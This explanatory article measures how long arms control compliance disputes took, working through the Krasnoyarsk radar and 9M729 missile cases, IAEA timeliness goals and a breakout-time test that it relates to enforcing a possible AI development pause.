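# How long past arms control compliance disputes took to resolve, and how that compares with AI breakout times

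## How is the length of a compliance dispute measured?

In an arms control agreement, states promise to limit or give up certain weapons, or the activities that lead to them. A compliance dispute is a disagreement between the parties over whether one of them is breaking the agreement. These disputes can last for years, and the accused state may keep building during the talks.

The length of past arms control compliance disputes bears on whether states could enforce an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI). If a state could break such an agreement and gain a decisive lead within a year, the other parties would have less than a year to notice, agree on what they had seen and respond. States have no such agreement yet, so the evidence has to come from older disputes over radars, missiles and nuclear material. *After Detection—What?*, by the American strategist Fred Iklé (1961), is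 the classic statement of the underlying problem, which is that catching a violator achieves little unless a response follows.

### Six dates

A dispute that runs its full course has six dates.

| Date | Event | Why it can be hard to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the violation | The accused state first does what the agreement forbids | Outsiders usually work it out afterwards |
| First evidence | Another party first holds evidence of the violation | Intelligence agencies may keep the date secret |
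| First charge | Another party first puts the accusation to the accused | The first approach may be private |
| Finding | A government or an international body formally states that a party is in violation | Different bodies may reach a finding years apart |
| Response | A party takes the first costly measure because of the violation | A measure can have several motives |
| Resolution | The dispute ends | It can end in three quite different ways |

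The detection lag is the time from the start of the violation to the first evidence of it. Consultation means talks between accuser and accused, in a treaty body or through diplomats, to clarify or correct the suspected violation. It mostly takes place between the charge and the finding but can continue long after both. Disputes do not always follow the order in the table. A government may impose sanctions before any international body has made a finding, and some disputes never produce a formal finding.

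The start of the violation is usually the least certain date. One reason, given by Brad Roberts (2001) in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, is that later treaties cover conduct that is less clear-cut than a nuclear test, which either happens or does not. For example, states may do defensive biological research but not offensive research, and a laboratory could shift gradually from one to the other without anyone being able to say which day the violation began.

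Even a formal finding of non-compliance may give only the year a violation began. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not turn civil material into weapons, and its Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, it dated the failures only as "since 2019", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). (The NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) Such cases can then go to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions binding on every UN member unless a permanent member of the Council vetoes them.

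Measuring from the first evidence raises a different difficulty, because evidence that convinces one government may not convince its allies. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many American allies did not believe it. Roberts added that other governments must find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to agree to penalties. The detection lag ends when one party has the evidence, so time spent on these arguments counts toward the later stages.

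The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research institute, lists possible responses, from inaction and diplomatic pressure to retaliatory breaches, sanctions and military action. Because protests have few consequences, the measured time includes them and ends at the first response with serious consequences, such as sanctions, suspension of the treaty or withdrawal from it.

A hypothetical case shows how much the resulting lengths can differ. Two neighbouring countries sign a treaty that bans a class of missile, and one starts building the missile anyway. Thirty months later, the other obtains a satellite photograph of a launcher. Its officials spend six months confirming what the photograph shows, then raise the matter privately in month 36. Two years of talks fail, and the accuser formally declares a violation in month 60. It imposes sanctions in month 66, and the builder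 scraps its missiles in month 90.

The dispute lasted seven and a half years from the start of the violation to the resolution, or four and a half years from the first charge. Sanctions came within six months of the finding but five and a half years after the violation began, so defenders and critics of the accuser's record could both cite accurate figures. A duration means very little without its start and end points, and which points to use depends on the question. The time from charge to resolution shows how long the diplomacy took, while the time from first evidence to response shows how quickly a government acted on what it knew.

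### What "resolved" can mean

In the invented case, the builder restored compliance by giving up its missiles. The dispute could also have ended in month 90 with a new settlement, perhaps one that allowed a small number of the missiles in exchange for something else, or with the accuser leaving the treaty and the missiles staying in place. Its length would be the same in all three cases, so an average of dispute lengths would not distinguish the collapse of a treaty from a return to compliance.

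Withdrawal from a treaty can be both the response and the resolution. A dispute that ends this way may seem to have a short final stage only because the accuser had nothing left to wait for. If a settlement collapses and the same accusation returns five years later, analysts must choose whether to count one long dispute or two short ones, and should say which they chose. Only a minimum length can be measured for a dispute that is still open.

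### Why detection alone deters little

Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote when governments were discussing a nuclear test ban and the debate was mostly about how to detect secret tests. He objected, as Roberts quotes him, that "detecting violations is not enough". A state considering cheating compares what it would gain with what it would lose, and exposure alone takes nothing from it. If the state thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", even a very high chance of detection will not stop it.

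He had made the same argument a year earlier in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), which describes four kinds of possible consequences of a violation. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further than that.

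Iklé did not expect much from most of these. According to Roberts, he thought world opinion was powerless because people soon forget, and he expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also saw that an injured country might not want to risk its long-term policies to punish a past violation. He considered military restoration weak too, because a violator gains if it escapes notice and otherwise ends up roughly where it would have been with no treaty.

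Some algebra, which is not Iklé's, makes the point exact. Let *p* be the chance of detection and *G* the gain from an undetected violation. If a caught violator only loses this gain, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − *p*)*G*, which is positive unless detection is certain. If a caught violator also suffers a penalty *L*, the expected gain is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative once *L* exceeds *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. At a 90% chance of detection, the penalty only has to exceed one ninth of *G*.

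That result assumes that the response arrives in time to take the gain away. If it comes too late, the violator keeps *G* whether or not the violation is detected, and its expected gain is *G* − *pL*. The penalty must then exceed *G*/*p*. At the same 90% chance of detection, this is ten ninths of the gain, or ten times the penalty needed when the response is timely.

Iklé thought that an injured state that punishes a violation must also be ready for a "double sacrifice", a heavier defence burden and the risk of a faster arms race. Forty years later Roberts found the situation somewhat better. The United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, many of them with their own bodies for handling complaints, and the Security Council had become a court of last resort that Iklé had hardly foreseen. But when a treaty has many members, cheating that threatens only a few of them may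 move only those few to act. Middle Eastern states, for example, took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

### Breakout time and the timing test

Breakout time is how long a violator needs, after deciding to break out, to obtain what the agreement was meant to prevent. The term is common in nuclear policy, where "breakout" often means that a state openly takes over an inspected enrichment plant and uses it to make weapons-grade uranium. For a missile ban, breakout time is how long the violator needs to field a useful number of the banned missiles. For a pause in AI development, the nearest equivalent is catch-up time, which is how long a follower advancing in secret needs to reach the capability at which the leader stopped.

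An agreement can stop a breakout only if

detection lag + response time < breakout time.

Response time here is the time from the first evidence to the response, including the charge, the consultation and the finding. The response window is the time other parties have left to act before the breakout succeeds. It equals the breakout time minus the detection lag.

If the builder in the example of the two neighbours needs 48 months to field enough missiles to matter, the 30-month detection lag leaves 18 months to respond. The accuser took 36 months to get from the photograph to sanctions, so it was 18 months late. Better satellites could have saved the treaty by cutting the detection lag to 6 months, which would have brought the total time from violation to sanctions down to 42 months. Faster decisions could also have saved it, if the accuser had taken 12 months instead of 36. But if the builder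 needs only 24 months, better satellites would not be enough. The accuser's 36 months of talking and deciding are longer than the breakout time, so the test fails even if somebody photographs the first launcher on the day work begins.

Breakout time starts when a state decides to break out, but the detection lag starts only when it commits a forbidden act. Any preparation the state can lawfully do in between shortens the time left to respond. The test is also generous to the agreement because it treats the first serious countermeasure as if it stopped the violator, so passing it is necessary but far from sufficient. Sanctions may take years to hurt, and withdrawing from a treaty frees the injured party to build its own missiles without removing anyone else's.

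### The IAEA's deadlines for detection

Nuclear inspection is the clearest case in which an international body has tied its detection deadlines to the speed of a possible breakout. The IAEA starts with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines this as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope). The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon. It uses these estimates to set timeliness goals for how quickly inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing, and these goals determine how often inspectors need to visit.

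| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) confirms that the goal for highly enriched uranium is still one month. The full set of goals appears in an older edition of the glossary, which Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) quotes. Longer goals may apply in states where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

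These goals look weak against the timing test because each is at least as long as the upper end of the conversion range beside it. If inspectors discover a diversion right at the deadline, no time is left to respond, and for metal that time ran out about three weeks earlier. Inspectors may discover it sooner. If they visit monthly and the diversion happens at a random time between visits, the average wait is about 15 days, which is still longer than the 7 to 10 days needed to convert metal.

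Cochran thought the figure for metal was realistic because he estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the goal was a month. He also argued that a month was far too short for diplomacy, because he thought IAEA staff could not write their report to the Board and have the Board report to the Security Council in that time.

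The conversion times describe a worst case. They assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They also leave out transport and final assembly. A less prepared state would take longer, possibly much longer, which would give the other parties more time to act. Even so, the goals cover only the detection lag, not the time that the Board and the Security Council take afterwards.

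The IAEA expects its inspections to deter "through the risk of early detection", and to deter more as its ability to detect improves. But on Iklé's reasoning, early detection matters because it leaves time to respond, and a government that doubts anyone will respond has little reason to fear being discovered early.

Inspectors also need access to meet the goals. The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and at the end of July it reminded Iran that a check on the highly enriched uranium was already overdue. Iran gave no access to the affected sites. By September 2026 the agency had been unable to monitor that uranium for over a year, according to the UK Government's statement to the agency's Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

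## How long did the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute take?

In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a huge radar under construction in central Siberia, north of Krasnoyarsk. The United States said the radar broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and the Soviet Union denied it for six years. In September 1989, about 74 months after the first sighting, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised unconditionally to dismantle the radar. The dispute ended with the Soviet Union back in compliance, but roughly ten years after construction began.

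### Why early-warning radars had to stand on the border

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against ballistic missiles, because a country with such a defence might feel safe enough to launch a nuclear attack. After a 1974 protocol, each side could defend only one area, either its capital or a field of intercontinental missiles.

A missile defence needs large radars to track incoming warheads and direct interceptors at them. These radars take longer to build than any other part of the system, and satellites can see them, whereas a country could stockpile interceptors indoors. A large radar in the wrong place would therefore be the earliest warning that a country was preparing a forbidden defence. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie reminded Secretary of State George Shultz in September 1988 that both sides had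 recognised this in 1972 and that it was the reason for limiting radars.

Both countries also wanted radars to warn them of an attack, and a warning radar can look much like one that directs a defence. So Article VI(b) of the treaty, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, allowed each country to place new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border that faces outward can detect approaching missiles but can't track them once they pass overhead, which limits its use for defending inland targets.

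Agreed Statement F, attached to the treaty, also restricted large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically from a flat face of fixed antennas. The two governments could build these radars at a permitted missile defence site, at a test range, or on the border for early warning. Radars for tracking objects in space or checking compliance with arms control agreements could be anywhere and face any direction.

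The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast across about 4,600 km of Soviet territory, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which set out the American case in August 1988. It was not at a missile defence site or a test range. An early-warning radar at that location plainly broke Article VI(b), but a satellite-tracking radar was legal there. Both sides knew the radar's location and orientation, so they argued about its purpose.

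Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, explained in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) how the Soviet government chose the site, drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. The military wanted to close a gap in its warning of attacks from the northeast. A lawful site, such as one near Norilsk in the far north, would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure. Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff preferred the cheaper inland site, with space tracking as the cover story.

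### The charge and the Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union raised complaints under the treaty in the Standing Consultative Commission, which met privately in Geneva. Each government sent a delegation led by its own commissioner, and a 1972 memorandum required two sessions a year. The commission had no neutral members, so it could not rule against either side. It also could not order an inspection, stop construction or impose a penalty.

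The Americans raised the issue of the radar quickly, and the State Department dated the discussions from July 1983, the month of the sighting. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) described that year's exchange in the commission, based on a leaked secret report. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop building until the two sides settled the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless". He said the radar would track the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft and help check that both countries kept their obligations in space.

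Ellis replied that the radar could not detect those spacecraft entering orbit or landing. It also closely resembled other radars that the Soviets had described as early-warning radars, and it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. American officials later pointed to the tilt of the antenna face, which suited watching the horizon for distant missiles better than tracking satellites high overhead. Soviet officials suggested that the beam's electrical axis would not match the tilt of the face. The Americans thought this made no difference, and added that other Soviet radars were better at tracking satellites.

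The commission had handled earlier complaints with some success. According to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, the Soviet Union had either explained or stopped the practices that Washington challenged before Ronald Reagan took office. Reagan's officials had less faith in the commission, and Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* found that it had a much smaller role during Reagan's first term. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and complained that "the problem is violations" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, 1985).

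By July 1988 the United States had raised the radar at eight commission meetings in a row. The meetings gave it a regular place to repeat the charge, but the Soviet Union could keep denying the charge and continue building between sessions.

### From the first finding to a private confession

On 23 January 1984, six months after the sighting, Reagan reported to Congress that the radar "almost certainly constitutes a violation" of the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). On 1 February 1985 he dropped the qualification, telling Congress that the Soviet Union "has violated the ABM Treaty" through the radar's siting, orientation and capability (Reagan Library, 1985).

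The radar charge convinced many of the administration's critics, unlike the chemical weapons charges of the same years. Krepon listed Robert McNamara, George Kennan and Gerard Smith among the arms control supporters who publicly rejected the Soviet explanation. Americans disagreed more about how much the violation mattered than about whether it had occurred. In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists thought the radar was an isolated matter that the two governments could settle by negotiation.

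The first known private Soviet admission came in the 42nd month of the dispute. Vitaly Katayev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry, wrote in an internal note of 24 December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced the interior. He also wrote that Moscow had given the Americans numerous explanations about space, which they disputed. The National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes government records, later released the note. Soviet officials kept giving the same explanation in public for almost three more years.

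In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress and their staff tour the unfinished radar, which was almost unheard of for a secret military site. The visitors thought the construction was shoddy, and the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* raised the possibility that the Soviets were tacitly admitting a mistake by allowing the tour. The Soviet Union stopped work on the site the following month.

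### Offers with conditions

By then, Soviet leaders were considering what they might get for giving up the radar. On 21 November 1987, six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum that the National Security Archive has published as *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They first proposed trading restrictions on Krasnoyarsk for restrictions on two American radars abroad. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

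That last resort became a public offer eight months later. On 19 July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, said the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Within days the official news agency, Tass, narrowed the offer to cover the equipment but not the station, the Los Angeles Times' *Tass Corrects Report on Radar Base Offer to U.S* (1988) reported.

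The treaty limited radars to give the United States years of warning. The United States would lose that warning if the buildings stayed up, because the Soviet Union could refit them much faster than it could start again. Washington therefore wanted the Soviet Union to demolish the transmitter and receiver buildings and blow up their foundations. Nitze and Timbie thought the power supply and support structures might stay, provided that the site could no longer give early warning and that rebuilding would take as long as the negotiators had expected in 1972.

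The treaty required a review every five years, and the one held in Geneva in August 1988 ended without agreement. In September Gorbachev offered to turn the station over to an international space agency, and on 27 October his government announced that it was giving the site to the Soviet Academy of Sciences as a civilian research centre. It said it would discuss altering or removing parts of the complex, but wanted similar measures for the two American radars. The United States called the transfer unsatisfactory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*.

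### The countercharge about Thule and Fylingdales

The American radars were at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Both sites had held early-warning radars before 1972, and the United States was replacing the old ones with large phased-array radars. The Soviet officials argued in their 1987 memorandum that Article VI forbade such radars outside a country's territory, and that the new models resembled radars used for missile defence.

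The State Department's answer relied on the wording of Article VI(b), in which each country promised not to deploy certain radars "in the future". The two sites were already in use when the treaty came into force, and nothing in the treaty prohibited modernising them. The United States also denied that the radars broke a separate ban on placing missile defence components abroad, because they were for early warning and could not serve as missile defence radars. The Soviet Union had itself claimed the right to replace old warning radars with phased-array models in several sessions of the commission.

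The American position had a weak point, since it relied on the treaty's silence and assumed that the permission applied to the site rather than the old equipment. A new phased-array radar is very different from the equipment it replaces. But even if the Soviet reading was right, two American violations would not have made Krasnoyarsk legal. The countercharge was more useful for bargaining, because it let Moscow offer to trade concessions instead of admitting fault, though Washington rejected every such trade.

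### Whether to declare a material breach

Five years after the sighting, the United States had long since made its finding but still had not decided how to respond. On 6 July 1988 Reagan's advisers met to discuss whether he should declare the radar a "material breach", which the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as a violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose. Powell explained to the president in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* that the declaration would give notice that the United States considered itself entitled to suspend some or all of the treaty. Without it, Washington could respond only in ways the treaty allowed.

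Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci, Attorney General Edwin Meese and the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted Reagan to declare the radar a material breach. Supporters argued that if the administration could not do so in such a clear case, later presidents would have little hope of acting on less clear ones. Twenty senators from both parties wrote to Reagan urging him to make the declaration.

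Shultz, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and General Ellis, who had first put the charge to the Soviet side, opposed the declaration. Shultz warned that the world would take it as a sign that the United States was preparing to leave the treaty. He thought this would be dangerous because the Soviet Union could build missile defences faster in the near term. He also thought the existing approach was working, since construction had stopped and Soviet officials had hinted that they might tear the radar down as part of START, a planned treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons.

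A few weeks later, Powell also raised a practical problem with Reagan in *ABM Treaty Review*. Nobody had identified a proportionate response, so the president would have had none ready after declaring a breach. Reagan decided not to declare one before or during the August review, but he kept the option open and told the Pentagon to develop possible responses. Late in the year, Carlucci replied in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci* that the Pentagon could not pay for a response out of existing programmes and that Congress was unlikely to provide new money.

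The United States had still not declared the radar a material breach two days before Reagan left office. On 18 January 1989, he wrote in his diary, "We do not have time to change that to a 'Material Breach,'" according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

The United States never responded to the Krasnoyarsk radar with a sanction, a suspension or a withdrawal. The closest it came was refusing to conclude START while the radar stood. That refusal had consequences for the Soviet Union, but it is hard to say when it began. In March 1985 a State Department official said only that progress in talks on defensive and space weapons would be "difficult" without a satisfactory outcome. By August 1988 the United States held that new arms agreements were impossible until the radar was gone.

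### The promise and the full length of the dispute

Gorbachev dropped the conditions in a letter to President George H. W. Bush in September 1989. Shevardnadze gave Secretary of State James Baker the same message that month at a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. On 23 October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*.

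| Date | Event | Months since first sighting |
|---|---|---|
| About 1979 | Construction begins | About 48 before |
| July 1983 | First sighting and first charge | 0 |
| January 1984 | US finding, "almost certainly" a violation | 6 |
| February 1985 | US finding without the qualification | 19 |
| December 1986 | Katayev concedes the breach in private | 41 |
| September 1987 | Members of Congress visit | 50 |
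| October 1987 | Soviet Union stops construction | 51 |
| July 1988 | First public offer to dismantle, with conditions | 60 |
| October 1988 | Transfer to the Academy of Sciences | 63 |
| September 1989 | Unconditional promise | 74 |
| October 1989 | Public admission | 75 |
| May 1990 | Dismantling has begun | 82 |

The start of construction is the least certain date. The Los Angeles Times put it a decade before Shevardnadze's speech, while American analysts in 1985 thought only that work had been going on for "several years" when the satellite found the radar. About four years is a surprisingly long time for such a large building to go undetected. The newspaper's 1985 account attributed the delay to cloud and the long northern night, which hid the site from photographic satellites.

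The United States reached a firm finding 19 months after it first saw the radar. Another 55 months, about three quarters of the total, passed before the promise. Almost 33 of those months came after Katayev had privately agreed with the accusation.

American officials did not see evidence of demolition until May 1990, eight months after Gorbachev's letter promising it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*. It is unclear when demolition finished. FBIS's *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991) shows that readers of the Moscow newspaper *Rabochaya Tribuna* were still proposing other uses for the site in January 1991, so part of the station may still have been standing. The dispute lasted at least 82 months if it is counted until the radar was physically removed.

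### How much the radar mattered

In the most alarming view, the Soviet Union meant to use the radar to manage a battle against incoming warheads. The senators who wrote to Reagan claimed that it would be about ten times as powerful as each radar in a nationwide defence that the United States had planned in 1969. They also noted that the inland site gave at least six minutes less warning than one on the border. They thought it made sense for the Soviet Union to accept that loss to be near missile fields only if the radar was there to defend the missiles.

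Intelligence analysts disagreed about how useful the radar would be for missile defence. Robert Gates of the CIA pointed out that such radars are fixed, open to direct attack and liable to be unable to detect targets after nuclear explosions (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*). Some analysts therefore doubted that they were much use for managing a missile defence. Another CIA official said that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars that would guide interceptors, but that this did not prove that Moscow intended to build a nationwide system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not think that the radar alone was a militarily significant violation. Even Carlucci, who wanted to declare a material breach, accepted that the radar by itself was not so severe a threat.

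The Soviets later said they had built a warning radar inland to save money. That account fits these doubts better than it fits the senators' theory. It also explains why the Soviet military would give up six minutes of warning, since the lawful site would have been much harder to build on.

The radar mattered to the treaty mainly as an early warning of a nationwide defence, and years of construction had already used up much of that warning. American estimates in the mid-1980s were that it would be operating by 1987 or 1988. The end of 1988 was 65 months after the sighting, but the Soviet Union took 74 months to promise unconditionally to remove the radar. On the estimated schedule, the radar would therefore have been working before that promise. The Soviet Union prevented this by voluntarily halting construction in October 1987. A nationwide defence would also have needed interceptors and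 other radars, so there was more time to stop the whole breakout than to stop this one radar.

### What changed Soviet policy

In 1989 Shevardnadze said that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth about the station, and he implied that the military had misled its civilian superiors. This may be right for the early years, but it is less convincing for the later ones, because Katayev had conceded the violation in 1986 and Shevardnadze himself had signed the 1987 memorandum that considered dismantling the equipment. For at least the last 22 months, the leaders knew they might give up the radar and were trying to get something in return.

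Soviet leaders wanted above all to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence, threatened to lead it out. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig (2013) found from Soviet documents that the leadership was eager to reduce nuclear arms and saw the programme as an obstacle. The radar weakened the Soviet case because Moscow was itself breaking the treaty it demanded that Washington respect. Shevardnadze told parliament that removing the station would save the treaty, open the way to START, and give the Soviet Union the standing to demand answers about the radars in Greenland and England.

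The threat to declare a material breach probably played a smaller part. At the time, the Los Angeles Times linked Karpov's offer of July 1988 to the debate in Washington two weeks earlier. But Soviet officials had drafted the same terms the previous November, so the threat can explain at most the timing of the offer. Reagan left office without declaring a breach, and the unconditional promise came eight months later.

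The United States' refusal to conclude START is the better explanation, and Krepon also gave it the most weight, since Gorbachev wanted and needed that treaty. The pressure worked because the Soviet leadership valued the treaty more than an unfinished radar.

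## How long did the 9M729 missile dispute take?

In 2013 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, which Russia calls the 9M729, that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty prohibited. Russia denied the accusation for six years and never withdrew the missile. The dispute ended with the treaty on 2 August 2019, about 75 months after the first accusation. The Krasnoyarsk dispute had taken almost as long, 74 months from the first sighting of the radar to the Soviet promise to dismantle it.

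### What the treaty banned

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach most NATO countries from Soviet territory. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe while negotiating with the Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up the whole class of weapon.

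The treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers. Neither side could produce or flight-test such missiles, and together they destroyed more than 2,600. Both could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft.

A cruise missile is a winged missile that flies like a small pilotless aircraft. Whether one was legal depended on what launched it and how far it could fly, and its range can't be determined from a satellite photograph. The two governments disagreed about the 9M729's range, which is a physical fact, whereas at Krasnoyarsk they had agreed on where the radar stood and argued about its purpose. The United States could not show how it knew the missile's range without helping Russia hide future violations.

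The treaty defines a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it has flown in a test, and a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover in its standard design before running out of fuel (Reagan Library, 1987). A cruise missile able to fly 2,000 km was therefore illegal on a ground launcher even if nobody had flown it more than 400 km.

### Two kinds of test

Countries often test missiles for ships and aircraft from land because it is easier. Article VII(11) allowed this if the missile was not meant for ground-based use. The launcher also had to be fixed at a test site, used only for tests, and distinguishable from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

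In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had exploited this exception (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). He said Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 km, which looked like a lawful test of a missile for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 km, which looked like a lawful test of a short-range ground missile. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

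So the American case depended on showing that both kinds of test involved the same missile. This was difficult because the 9M729 closely resembled other cruise missiles from the same design bureau, Novator, including one for the lawful short-range Iskander system. Russia was also testing permitted missiles at the same site, and Coats thought Russia had probably counted on them to hide the violation.

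Coats's account comes from one side of the dispute. He gave it when the United States was already preparing to leave the treaty, and he published no flight data. But his account is specific about the method, and he said Russia had refused to answer questions about the fixed-launcher tests despite receiving detailed information about them.

### Five years before the first charge

Coats estimated that Russia began secretly developing the missile by the mid-2000s. The treaty allowed development until the first flight test, as The Moscow Times (2018) pointed out, so the violation began with the tests, which Coats dated to the late 2000s. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, American officials noticed worrying activity as early as 2008.

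The detection lag may therefore have been very short. But a long flight from a fixed launcher would have looked lawful at the time, and Coats did not say when Russia first used a mobile launcher or when analysts connected the two. The United States may have had only a suspicion in 2008.

The Obama administration began mentioning its concerns to members of Congress in late 2011, about a year after the Senate approved New START, a separate treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It raised them with Russia in 2013. The first approach is usually dated to May, but the State Department's published reports give only the year. Counting from another month that year would put the total between 68 and 79 months.

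In July 2014 the State Department formally found that Russia was violating its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile of prohibited range. The finding came 14 months after the first charge and about six years after the first signs of a possible violation. Russia was still testing the missile at the time and finished a full flight-test programme by 2015.

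### The Special Verification Commission

The treaty set up the Special Verification Commission to handle such disputes. Article XIII required the parties to meet there if either asked, to resolve compliance questions and agree on ways to make the treaty work better. The article set no deadline for holding a session after a request or for settling a complaint, and it included no procedure for what should happen if the talks failed.

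The two governments settled some of the details in a December 1988 memorandum, which the Federation of American Scientists describes. Each sent a representative, a deputy and whatever advisers it needed, and the two senior representatives took turns presiding. They normally met in Geneva, could set up working groups of experts and kept their discussions confidential. A document recording their results was public unless both sides agreed otherwise.

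Like the commission that discussed Krasnoyarsk, this one had no neutral members and could not issue rulings or punish violations. Its delegates also could not settle a dispute on their own judgement. The White House's *Special Verification Commission* (1989) required the American delegation to carry out the president's instructions under the direction of the National Security Council.

The commission was busy at first. Its first session opened on 6 June 1988, five days after the treaty took effect, and lasted almost six weeks. Its most important agreement, from December 1989, set rules for carrying out inspections, down to feeding and housing the inspectors. It also settled several disputes over inspections. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia and the United States on the commission, and the Acronym Institute's *INF Implementation Agreements* records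 seven agreements that the five countries signed at the 21st session.

Much of this work ended when the inspections did. The treaty allowed inspections for 13 years, and they ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Even before then, inspectors could visit only the types of sites the treaty specified, such as declared missile bases, and had no general right to search suspicious sites. Reif (2016) reported in *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* that the commission last met in 2003. It had been idle for more than ten years by the time of the American finding.

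The United States did not request a session until October 2016. Radio Liberty's *U.S. Calls For Meeting With Russia Over Missile Treaty Dispute* (2016) called the request a policy reversal. The five delegations met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November, 28 months after the finding. Either side could have called a meeting at any time, so the treaty's rules do not explain the delay.

The Americans and Russians each raised their complaints and made no progress. They met again thirteen months later, from 12 to 14 December 2017. That session ended with a statement that the treaty still mattered for international security and that the participants would work to preserve it. Russia continued to deny having tested the missile to a prohibited range. The commission met for a total of five days during the 75-month dispute.

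### What Washington would not show

The State Department's 2014 report did not name the missile, describe it or give any evidence. Governments have good reason to withhold evidence that could expose how they collected it. Russia could use an exact flight path to work out which sensors had tracked the test, or an internal document to find the person who passed it on. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation.

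The United States told Russia much more in private than it told the public. The State Department's 2018 report said the United States had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, Russia's designation for the launcher's chassis, and the names of the companies that built the missile and launcher. These details were enough for Russia to know which missile the United States meant.

The public silence still helped Russia. Russian officials would not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States released its designation in late 2017. According to Coats, they then admitted it existed but said its range was lawful. The United States had waited more than three years after its finding to release the name, although outside analysts were already using it in February 2017.

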